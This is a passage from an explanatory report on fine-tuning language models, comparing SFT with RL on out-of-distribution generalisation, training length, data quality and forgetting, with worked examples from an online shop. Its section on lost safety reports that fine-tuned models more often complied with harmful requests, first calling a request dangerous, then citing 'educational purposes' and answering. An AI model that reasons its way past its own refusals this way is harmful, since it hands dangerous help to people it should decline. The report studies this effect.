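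Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on ID images and 59.3% on OOD images, while training only the output layer averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Full fine-tuning had the higher OOD accuracy of the two on only two of the ten shifts, where the OOD images closely resembled the ID data. Training the output layer first and then the whole network was the best method on both kinds of images, averaging 85.7% ID and 68.9% OOD.

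Distortion can therefore be recognised when training only the output layer gives a lower ID score and a higher OOD score than full fine-tuning, and stopping full fine-tuning early doesn't close the gap. Even when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen by OOD accuracy, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the output layer alone. The features of ID images also moved further than those of OOD images, though only by about 13% in one dataset.

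This mechanism could plausibly explain the failure when a team adds a classification layer to a model such as BERT. It is a poor explanation for the failures on the card game and Sokoban, where the models answered through their original output layer and could still solve the puzzles under the old rule.

### An order for the checks

The easiest check is to read some of the failed answers. If the shop finds many disputes labelled "billing", it has a likely cause. Counting the answers for each label also helps. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a logic test with the labels true, false and unknown. A new random seed cut the share of true items that a model labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, with no change on the other labels. The model was answering "unknown" where it had answered "true", which is more a change in the label it tends to choose than a loss of reasoning ability.

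Next, the team should check whether the scoring program can find the answers in the model's output. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on short factual answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the share of answers that the program couldn't extract rose from 6% to 45%. Scores on tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. Scores on MMLU, which were computed by comparing the probabilities of the options, barely moved. A human reader or a more lenient program can recover correct answers that are badly formatted. If the score is still low after that, the format wasn't the main problem.

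Comparing label probabilities also avoids the need to extract answers from the model's text, but it can change the conclusion. On a product-search task, Choi found that fine-tuning seemed to make an 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive to wording when it wrote its answers freely, but not when it chose between two labels. More than 99.8% of the free answers were valid labels, so extraction errors can't explain the difference. The team should use the same method before and after fine-tuning, and preferably report results for both methods.

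If the model's answers are readable, the team can score whether the new rule permits each one. This works well when the new rule changes the permitted answers, as in numbered Sokoban. It is less useful for the shop, because "billing" is a permitted label under both rules. The shop could make the check informative by asking for A, B or C instead of the department names.

Scoring the same answers under the old rule then takes minutes. Suppose the 400 disputes produce 88 correct answers, 290 that match the old rule, 10 other labels and 12 unreadable answers. The old rule accounts for 290 of the 312 failures, so the model is mostly failing to follow the new instruction. Before attributing this to fine-tuning, the shop should give the original model the same prompt. If that model also answers "billing" on most of the disputes, the instruction may be unclear.

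If the old rule explains few of the failures, the shop should vary difficulty and wording separately. It could test the model on short disputes under the new rule, long email threads under the old rule, and long threads under the new rule. A drop on long threads under both rules, but not on short disputes, would indicate trouble with length. If the model handles each change alone but fails when they occur together, training on varied instructions may not be enough, as in the card game, and the shop could try adding examples with written reasoning. Before paying for new data, the shop should repeat the checks on a model trained with another seed. In the low-resource language experiments, three runs that differed only in their seed left out the requested answer line 3%, 10% and 41% of the time.

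## Choosing training length, data and base model

A fine-tuning run tests one combination of training length, dataset and base model. Changing any of the three can turn a drop in OOD performance into a gain, which helps explain why careful studies of SFT disagree.

### One pass and eight passes

Ren and colleagues trained their base models on 20,480 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, with a long chain of thought before each answer. The team kept only solutions whose final answer passed an automatic check.

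After one pass over the data, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved from 77.8% to 90.5% on MATH-500, but it had gained only a few points on coding and science and had become worse at following instructions. In a run with a fifth of the learning rate, coding also fell from the base model's 37.5% to 34.4%. A team that stopped training after one pass could reasonably have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

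The results changed over eight passes. The table gives averages over three seeds. The coding scores are from LiveCodeBench (511 programming problems), the science scores from GPQA-Diamond, and the instruction-following scores from IFEval.

| Passes | MATH-500 | Coding | Science | Instruction following | Tokens per coding answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 800 |
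| ¼ | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 14,700 |
| 1 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 18,800 |
| 2 | 93.4% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 16,600 |
| 4 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 13,400 |
| 8 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 12,600 |

Every score dipped, recovered and then passed the base model's. At the end of training, the standard deviation between seeds was below one point for all three OOD tests. The gain in instruction following is the least certain, because it is only 4 points and a test of this size has a sampling error of about 2 points.

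The dip seems to come partly from unfinished answers, because the model learned to write at length before it learned to reach a conclusion. A quarter of the way through the first pass, its MMLU-Pro answers averaged 27,300 tokens, against a limit of 32,768. In one sample from halfway through the pass, the model derived an equation it couldn't solve, repeatedly noted that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. A lower token limit would probably deepen the dip.

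The comparison also doesn't control for output length. After eight passes, the model wrote about 16 times as many tokens per coding problem as the base model. The base model was given only an instruction and no solved examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain a better prompt could have achieved.

### Repetition, coverage and overfitting

Eight passes involve more weight updates than one, so the extra updates might explain the improvement by themselves. To test this, Ren's team compared three runs of 640 updates each:

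| Training data | Examples per update | Coding | Science | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,500 problems, eight passes | 32 | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| About 20,000 problems, one pass | 32 | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| About 20,000 problems, eight passes | 256 | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

The first two runs processed the same number of examples, and training repeatedly on a small set worked better than training once on a large set. The third run did best, but it processed eight times as many examples, so its advantage comes from more computation as well as more variety.

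Too many passes over the training data can hurt performance, but the learning rate matters more than the number of passes. With a gradually falling rate, the coding score reached 58.0% after sixteen passes. With a constant rate twice as high, it peaked at 51.3% after four passes and fell to 30.9% after sixteen, below the base model. Over the same period, the MATH-500 score fell by less than 3 points, while the score on the harder AIME problems fell from 56.7% to 37.0%. Severe overfitting can therefore go undetected on an ID test where the model is nearly perfect.

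Ren and colleagues suggest answer length as a rough guide to the stage of training, because answers were long during the early dip and again at some of the overfitted checkpoints. Length is not a reliable guide, though, because after fourteen passes at the high rate, coding answers were slightly shorter than at the peak but only 34.8% were correct.

### Complete solutions and poor ones

The team also kept the schedule fixed and changed the data. These are the final scores for Qwen3-14B-Base:

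| Training data | Coding | Science | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| Verified solutions with long chains of thought | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the chains of thought | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath solutions to the same problems | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, with long chains of thought | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

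(The paper also gives 44.1% for the base model's science score in one table.)

NuminaMath contains short solutions written by people, often with steps missing. Training on them lowered all three OOD scores, and even MATH-500 fell by 3 points. Researchers who used only this dataset would have wrongly attributed these drops to SFT instead of the flawed data.

The solutions without chains of thought also help separate the effect of better reasoning from that of better answer format. A base model can lose points because the scoring program can't find its answer, and almost any clean training data might fix that. If the short solutions teach the format as well as the long ones do, format accounts for at most 6 or 7 of the 21.5 points gained on science.

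Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 3 × 5 + 9 = 24. It contains no science or programming, but training on it improved performance in both. The researchers think the model learned general habits such as checking a result and abandoning a bad approach. This transfer depended on the base model. InternLM2.5-20B gained less than a point on MATH-500 from Countdown training and lost 11.5 points on instruction following.

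The short solutions gave the best instruction following. If the online shop is mainly worried about a changed labelling rule, the data with the largest gains in science may not be the best for its purpose.

### Smaller and weaker base models

With the same long solutions and eight passes, smaller models in the Qwen3 family gained much less:

| Base model | Coding, before and after | Science, before and after | Instruction following, before and after |
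|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 9.1%, 7.0% | 14.3%, 9.4% | 35.0%, 33.7% |
| 4 billion | 20.6%, 24.4% | 14.6%, 37.9% | 49.2%, 47.7% |
| 8 billion | 29.1%, 31.0% | 37.5%, 48.5% | 54.8%, 56.6% |
| 14 billion | 37.5%, 55.1% | 41.8%, 63.3% | 64.2%, 68.9% |

Guessing on the science test would give 25%, so the two smallest models must often have failed to give a readable answer at the start. Part of the 4-billion-parameter model's large gain may come from giving readable answers more often. The smallest model never got past the stage of very long answers. After eight passes, its science answers still averaged 28,200 tokens, and in one sample it repeated the same check of three numbers dozens of times until it reached the limit.

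Short solutions suited this model better, raising its instruction following to 40.6% and its science score to 27.1%, which is about the level of guessing but far above 9.4%. A team with a small model should therefore try short reference answers before concluding that fine-tuning doesn't help.

Factors other than model size also matter, and an early drop in performance may not fully reverse. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM base model, improved from 7.8% to 43.8% on coding, but its instruction following fell from 55.2% to 26.5% early in training and had recovered only to 42.3% by the end.

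### The loss of safety

Training on long solutions also made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues used 300 such requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training and 53.7% after eight passes over the long solutions. After training on the same solutions without chains of thought, the rate was 23.3%, a rise small enough to be sampling error, so the mathematics itself is unlikely to be the cause.

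After training on long solutions, the model often wrote that a request was dangerous, then that an answer would serve "educational purposes", and then answered. A program that searched for such phrases flagged 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training on short solutions and 67.3% after training on long ones. Short solutions made this kind of reasoning five times as common but barely raised compliance, which suggests that the reasoning isn't enough by itself to make the model comply. The researchers' explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that the model learned to persist through obstacles and treated its refusal as one more obstacle.

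### Why other studies found an early peak

Jin and colleagues found that out-of-distribution performance on Chu's card game and navigation tasks peaked early in SFT and then declined, nearly the reverse of a dip and recovery. On all three tasks they tracked, an earlier SFT checkpoint beat the model that had completed SFT and then RL. They conclude that RL mostly restores what the model lost through too much SFT.

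*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports that OOD performance peaks about 20% of the way through SFT. The researchers tested checkpoints at regular intervals and picked the one with the highest OOD score. Comparing that checkpoint with the last RL checkpoint favours SFT, because only SFT benefits from the selection. But text navigation scores fell too far in Chu's experiments for luck to explain the whole decline.

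Three differences might explain why one team saw a recovery and the other a decline.

Answer length explains the dip in coding scores. When Ren's team trained the 14-billion-parameter model on short solutions, its score hardly dipped, staying between 35.9% and 40.4% at every checkpoint. It also didn't peak early and then collapse, so short answers alone don't cause the decline that Jin's team saw.

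Narrow data alone doesn't explain the decline. Countdown is about as narrow as the card game, yet the 14-billion-parameter model's science score kept rising through eight passes of training on Countdown.

The kind of OOD test is the explanation that best fits the results. Jin and colleagues tested the trained task under a changed rule, which made the practised answer wrong. Ren and colleagues mostly tested other subjects, where the training data did not contradict the right answer and careful working was useful. Their test closest to such a conflict was IFEval, which requires answers in particular forms, and scores on it rose only slightly and sometimes fell.

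This explanation is still a conjecture, because neither team tested it directly. To settle it, one could train a model on Countdown with long chains of thought, then test every checkpoint on a version in which, for example, the minus sign means addition. Data and answer length would probably also affect the result, since Lin's team found that varied instructions and written reasoning each prevented some of the collapse under new rules.

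### Matching the samples that RL uses

Comparisons of SFT with RL raise a further problem, which is how much data each method receives. A common RL method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and compares their scores r with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. RL uses all eight answers for training, whereas ordinary SFT would use one.

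Hou and colleagues asked whether this difference explains RL's advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on about 17,400 mathematics questions and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per question raised it to only 34.9 when a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the solutions. When the RL-trained model wrote them, SFT raised it to 38.7.

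They then enlarged the SFT data in steps. Matching the number of correct answers that RL had produced gave about 39,600 examples and brought SFT close to RL. Matching the total gave about 138,000, of which 98,600 had wrong final answers. These are the averages at that size, with the standard errors that the paper reports:

| Method | Average on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| RL | 43.8 ± 0.4 |
| SFT, all solutions from the RL-trained model | 43.7 ± 0.4 |
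| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 ± 0.4 |
| SFT, half from each | 41.3 ± 0.4 |
| SFT, all solutions from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 ± 0.4 |

With a good mixture, SFT seems to catch up with RL in generalisation, but the evidence for the paper's conclusion that it overtakes RL is thin. SFT's 0.6-point lead is about the size of its standard error, and it comes from the best of several mixtures, selected on the same benchmarks used to measure the lead. Each result also comes from a single training run. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5.

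Training on 138,000 examples from Qwen3-14B still left SFT 7 points behind, so quantity alone wasn't enough. The successful data came mostly from a model that had already gone through RL, so this recipe can't replace RL for a team that has no such model. A similar caution applies to Ren and colleagues' comparison, where SFT beat GRPO by 55.1% to 44.0% on coding with the same questions and number of updates. The SFT model learned from a larger model's solutions, while the GRPO model had only its own attempts.

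The wrong answers did surprisingly little harm, as the average only moved from 43.7 to 43.4 when Hou's team replaced about 10,000 of them with correct ones. Two language models graded samples of the wrong solutions and judged the intermediate steps right or mostly right in 91% and 82% of cases. Together with the NuminaMath result, this suggests that complete working can matter more than a correct final answer.

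Here, training on fewer distinct solutions for more passes lowered scores when the total number of training examples was roughly constant. Ren's team had found that repetition worked better than coverage, but they varied the number of problems, used much longer solutions than the RL-trained model probably wrote, and trained at five times the learning rate. Neither result is a general rule, so a team should try both approaches on its own data.

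Hou and colleagues think more solutions help by covering rarer methods. A language model sorted the methods in the solutions into 138 kinds, such as parity arguments. One solution per question from the RL-trained model covered 101 of them, and eight covered 132. The team also analysed a one-layer network in which each question has K correct methods and each OOD question can be solved by only one. SFT generalises to a method if its share of the training solutions is at least 1/ln K, and gives the right answer at most half the time if the share is 1/K or less. For K = 100, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. RL learns all the methods equally in this network, but the analysis assumes that RL can reward every correct answer directly, without finding it by sampling.

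### Scores below guessing

A problem with the MMLU-Pro scores in that study's averages affects its main comparison. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should give about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. Lost knowledge alone would not put a model so far below chance. Most of the trained model's answers were probably unfinished or in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

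The paper explains only that the team used the default chat template of a standard testing program. It doesn't give the rule for extracting answers or discuss these scores. Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for the same base model when they prompted it to put the letter of its answer in a box, so the model could do far better than 9.2%.

Unfinished answers are a likely cause of the fine-tuned model's low MMLU-Pro score. Hou's team trained for one pass at the same low learning rate at which Ren's 14-billion-parameter model was still writing about 23,000 tokens per MMLU-Pro question. The score also fell as the share of Qwen3-14B's solutions in the training data grew, from 21.3% at a 30% share to 3.8% at 50% and about 1% at 70% or more. This would be consistent with the model having picked up the long style without learning to finish, but confirming it would require checking the answers themselves.

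A related test, MMLU-Pro+, shows the same pattern. The last column is the average of the ten tests other than these two. All the SFT models here trained on one solution per question.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro+ | Average of 12 | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 21.0 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 45.7 | 31.8 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's solutions | 19.4 | 13.8 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
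| SFT, 70% of those and 30% from Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 15.1 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions | 1.1 | 0.8 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

Without the two tests, RL's lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions shrinks from about 9 points to 3, and its lead over the 70/30 mixture almost disappears, even before the number of samples is matched. The paper gives only averages for the larger datasets, so readers can't repeat this calculation for them. But SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions initially trailed RL by 5 points, and the two tests account for 3.7 of those. More data may therefore have closed much of the gap just by getting the model to finish its answers in a readable form.

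Even RL's improvement over the base model is concentrated in two of the ten remaining tests. Four-fifths of it comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 10.9 to 42.9, and a planning benchmark, where it rose from 23.3 to 50.1. RL gained an average of 1.7 points on the other eight.

### Saving and choosing checkpoints

The 14-billion model's OOD scores were lowest a quarter of the way through the first pass, and instruction following took more than two passes to recover. The late declines appeared even later, so a team should save checkpoints often at first and then at growing intervals. If the shop trains on its 5,000 complaints in batches of 50, one pass takes 100 updates, and it could save the model after 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 updates. At each checkpoint it should measure the ID score, every OOD score separately, the share of unfinished or unreadable answers and, if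 the model will talk to customers, the rate of harmful compliance.

To choose among the checkpoints without touching the final test, it could set aside 150 of its 600 phone transcripts and 100 of its 400 delivery disputes under the new rule. Invented results might look like this:

| Updates | Control complaints (ID) | Phone calls, development set | New rule, development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 66% | 58% |
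| 100 | 86% | 75% | 49% |
| 400 | 90% | 77% | 25% |
| 800 | 91% | 76% | 20% |

The last checkpoint has the best ID score. The phone scores of the last three checkpoints are too close to rank, because each has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The new-rule score falls too far for sampling error to explain. If the shop expects the rule to change, it should choose the checkpoint at 100 updates or, better, retrain with varied instructions and plot the curves again. It then runs the chosen model once on the remaining 450 transcripts and 300 disputes and reports those scores.

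A published comparison should also include the sample budget, which covers the number of distinct questions, the solutions per question, the share of wrong solutions, the model that wrote them, the number of passes and the learning rate schedule. The budget should count discarded solutions too. Hou and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts per question to get one correct solution, so a dataset of 15,607 examples could have taken as many as 2.2 million attempts to produce.

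## Checking what else fine-tuning changed

After fine-tuning on 5,000 complaints, the online shop's model may label complaints well but be worse than before at translating, following instructions or refusing harmful requests. Tests on complaints would miss most of this. The loss hardly matters if the model only labels complaints, because the shop can send every other request to the original model. If it also has to answer customers, the shop needs to test whether it has kept its other abilities, as well as how accurately it labels complaints.

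### Running a retention test

The team chooses tasks that have nothing to do with the training data but that users depend on. It runs the model on them just before and just after fine-tuning, with the same prompts, token limits and scoring program. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, summarise such a test with two numbers. Let A(M, T) be the accuracy of model M on task T, and let T₁ to T_m be the unrelated tasks:

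$$\text{gain} = A(M_{after}, T) - A(M_{before}, T), \qquad \text{drop} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[A(M_{before}, T_j) - A(M_{after}, T_j)\big]$$

Suppose the shop's labelling accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, while instruction following falls from 70% to 58%, summarising falls from 80% to 78% and translation rises from 85% to 86%. The gain in labelling is 15 points, and the average drop on the other three tasks is (12 + 2 − 1)/3, or about 4.3 points. That average makes the damage look mild, although instruction following fell by 12 points.

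Averages from real evaluations hide differences in the same way. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports how Llama3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro scores changed after SFT on LIMO, a set of mathematics problems. Scores fell in all 14 subject areas, by 2.7% on average, but by 12% in engineering and only 0.1% in business. Scores in physics and chemistry also fell more than most, even though these subjects are close to mathematics.

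Some requests require both an old ability and a new one. In an example from *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT raised the share of correct mathematics answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed the format specified in the prompt. A retention suite should therefore include a few combined requests, such as "Label this complaint and explain the label in one French sentence".

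One run of each method is not enough to compare two training methods, because a method can forget less simply by learning less. The usual solution is to train many models with different settings and plot each as a point, with the target score on one axis and the average score on old tasks on the other. A run with 85% on the target and 70% on old tasks is better than one with 83% and 66%. If another run has 90% and 60%, neither it nor the 85% run is better on both scores. The runs that no other run beats on both scores form the Pareto frontier, and the fair comparison is between the two methods' frontiers at the same target score.

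A drop in a retention score needs the same checks for unreadable answers and wrong formats as any other failure. Chen and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on the arithmetic game Countdown. A win rate this low probably means the model carried a habit from Countdown into ordinary conversation, and reading ten answers would show whether it did.

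### Mathematics training and other abilities

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that did well on mathematics and found that many had not improved in other areas. Models fine-tuned with RL transferred their gains more consistently than models fine-tuned with SFT. Because the models also differed in size and data, the team ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base with about 47,000 mathematics examples. They trained the SFT models on solutions by Qwen3-32B, either with or without its long "thinking" text, and rewarded the RL model for correct final answers.

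| Test | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of 4) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (average of 4) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning (average of 4) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| IFEval, from the non-reasoning group | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval, from the non-reasoning group | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

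(The averages come from the individual scores. The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

SFT on mathematics seems to have improved other reasoning, but nearly all of the improvement comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored only 10.7 and the SFT models almost 70. Both SFT models got worse at programming. SFT also seems to have harmed performance on non-reasoning tasks, though this harm is partly doubtful. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up statements, and guessing would score 50% in its usual two-option form. A score of 2.3 suggests that the scoring program could rarely find a usable answer.

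The fall in instruction following may depend on training length. Ren and colleagues used the same base model and teacher, and saw an early collapse on IFEval reverse by the eighth pass. However, their data and settings differed, so longer training might not have restored instruction following in the SFT models here.

Huan and colleagues also propose a Transferability Index. For each group of tests, they average the relative gains, (new score − base score)/base score, and then divide the result by the average for mathematics:

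$$TI_{other} = \frac{\Delta R_{other}}{\Delta R_{math}} \times 100$$

The index is 741.5 for SFT without long reasoning and 79.6 for RL, although RL did better on both groups of tests. The SFT model's index is high because the model learned little mathematics, which makes the denominator small, and because its low base score on ACPBench turns the rise there into a relative gain of 548%. Without ACPBench, its index would be about −25. A table of the absolute score change on each test is a safer way to report transfer.

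The paper's first version attributed the better transfer to RL. A later version's abstract attributes it to on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just produced, whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning.

### KL divergence and forgetting

On-policy training may preserve old abilities because it changes the model's output less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make a precise version of this claim. They argue that the amount a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task. If π₀ is the base model, π the fine-tuned model and τ the new task's inputs, the quantity is

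$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

For example, suppose the shop accepts either "billing" or "payments" as the label for a complaint, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The reference answers always use "payments", and SFT moves the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9. Then

$$D = 0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} = 1.66 - 0.30 = 1.36$$

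The model was right every time both before and after training, so the whole shift was unnecessary. RL with a reward for either word would have left the probabilities unchanged and D at 0. Long answers have too many possible texts to sum over, so researchers estimate D from samples.

The strongest evidence comes from a toy experiment. The team trained a small image network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on digits only. In this second stage, any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0 or 8. Many different solutions could therefore score perfectly, as in the shop's example. A quadratic curve based on D explained 96% of the variation (R²) in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

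The team then worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original output, and used them for SFT. This caused less forgetting than RL did. In this setting, at least, the choice of labels mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL.

For language models, the team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The fit was looser, with an R² of 0.71. RL hardly lowered the benchmark scores, while SFT lowered them more as the score on the new task rose. However, the SFT runs used learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and above. Other researchers have found much less forgetting at a tenth of that, so the SFT frontier might look better if it included such runs. The mathematical argument also has a gap. Under simplifying assumptions, RL finds the correct solution with the smallest reverse KL divergence,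 but the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence with π and π₀ swapped.

Chen and colleagues checked the claim in their own experiments and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks. Squared, that is 0.27, so a straight line would explain about a quarter of the variation. Some of their results for two small models show why:

| Model and target task | Training | KL divergence | Drop on other tasks |
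|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | SFT on the initial model's own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 points |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | RL | 0.4 | 0.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | RL | 70.6 | −0.6 points |

The last row has by far the largest divergence and no forgetting. Divergences on different tasks seem to be on different scales, perhaps because divergence accumulates over longer answers, and pooling the tasks weakens the correlation. But the prediction also failed within single tasks. In four of six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the kind with the larger divergence caused less forgetting. The estimates used only 100 examples, so some of these reversals could be noise.

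RL had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in all six cases. KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign when a team compares runs on one task, and measuring it requires no data from old tasks. It can't replace a retention test, and a value of 3 means little by itself.

### Remedies and what they cost

Two studies each report results for several remedies. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on medical calculations, such as computing a risk score from a patient note. Their general score is an average across tests of instruction following, school mathematics and programming. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors and reported the average change in score on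 four general benchmarks.

| Method | Medical calculations: target score | General score afterwards | Invented authors: target score | Change in general scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 55.8% | 38.1% | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| SFT with a small learning rate | 53.4% | 69.2% | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| Averaging the weights | 40.1% | 64.4% | 82.5% | −15.7 points |
| LoRA | 26.6% | 48.3% | 82.3% | −7.4 points |

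**A smaller learning rate** is easy to try. On the medical task, reducing it from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ lowered the target score by 2 points and reduced the loss of general abilities by 31. On the task about invented authors, it lowered the target score by 18 points, which is most of what the model had to learn. The difference is probably due to the data. Lin, Wang and colleagues found that the models already gave high probabilities to most tokens in the medical solutions, whereas nobody can predict an invented author's birthplace. The shop's task is closer to the medical one. It might not even need a rate as low as 10⁻⁶, because when the training answers were bare labels for product searches, the larger rate did about as well on both the target task and general abilities.

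Prashant and colleagues offer a way around the trade-off. They show that the forgetting caused by one training step has an upper bound that grows with the learning rate η times the square root of the current loss L. Their method, FINCH, therefore sets

$$\eta = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L}}$$

where κ is a constant. When the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles, so the model takes small steps while the data are still strange to it. FINCH reached 83.3% on the invented authors with no loss in general scores (+0.1 points). Over three tasks and two models, general scores fell by an average of 0.7 points, compared with 10.3 for standard SFT. The largest model had 8 billion parameters.

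Both studies measured retention and in-distribution performance on the target task, but not performance under distribution shift. A moderate learning rate probably helps under shift too if the alternative is a rate high enough to cause overfitting, as in the runs where Ren and colleagues doubled the rate.

**Averaging the weights** means mixing the base weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

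$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Averaging the original and fine-tuned models requires no further training, only a test of several values of the mixing weight α. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the averaged model kept general knowledge and also beat the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning domain. They explain that averaging balances the error from too little fine-tuning, which leaves the model badly adapted, against the error from too much, which makes it fit noise in its training set.

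In the table, however, averaging preserved general abilities on medical calculations but lost 16 points on the target. On the invented authors it did more damage than plain SFT, which is odd because the averaged model lies between the original and the fine-tuned one. The team chose each method's settings by target score, which may have favoured an aggressive training run with little averaging. Averaging can preserve old abilities, but the result depends on α and on the run. Researchers originally developed it to make image models more robust to shifts in the target task, but these studies hardly test it on language models under such shifts.

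**Training on the model's own outputs** works only if the outputs stay up to date. Chen and colleagues compared SFT on answers from a larger model with RL, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Target task | SFT: gain, drop | RL: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |

SFT on correct answers that the initial model had written also caused severe forgetting. As training changes the model, those answers are no longer typical of it. When the team had Qwen models write new answers at the start of every pass, SFT reached the same target accuracy as before with little or no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found something similar with an RL method that learned only from the current model's correct answers.

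Generating the answers takes time, and the team needs a way to check them. The model also has to get some right already, so the method doesn't help with facts it would never guess. It suits labelling complaints well, because the answers are short and the shop knows the correct labels. Of the four remedies, only this one has direct evidence of both benefits in language models, since RL also raised scores under changed rules in the card game and navigation experiments. However, in a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

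**LoRA** has only a modest effect on retention. On the invented authors, it learned almost as much as full fine-tuning and lost 7.4 points instead of 9.6. Its poor results on medical calculations are weak evidence about forgetting because it had hardly learned the task, scoring 27% on the target. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. One of the three models also had exactly the same general score, 12.4%, at both learning rates, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than gradual forgetting. Awadalla and colleagues found LoRA about as robust as full fine-tuning, so there is no reason to expect better OOD performance from it on the target task either.

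LoRA lets the shop switch the correction BA on for complaints and off for everything else, an advantage these scores don't measure. This preserves every old ability as long as the software can tell which requests are complaints.

### Behaviour that accuracy tests miss

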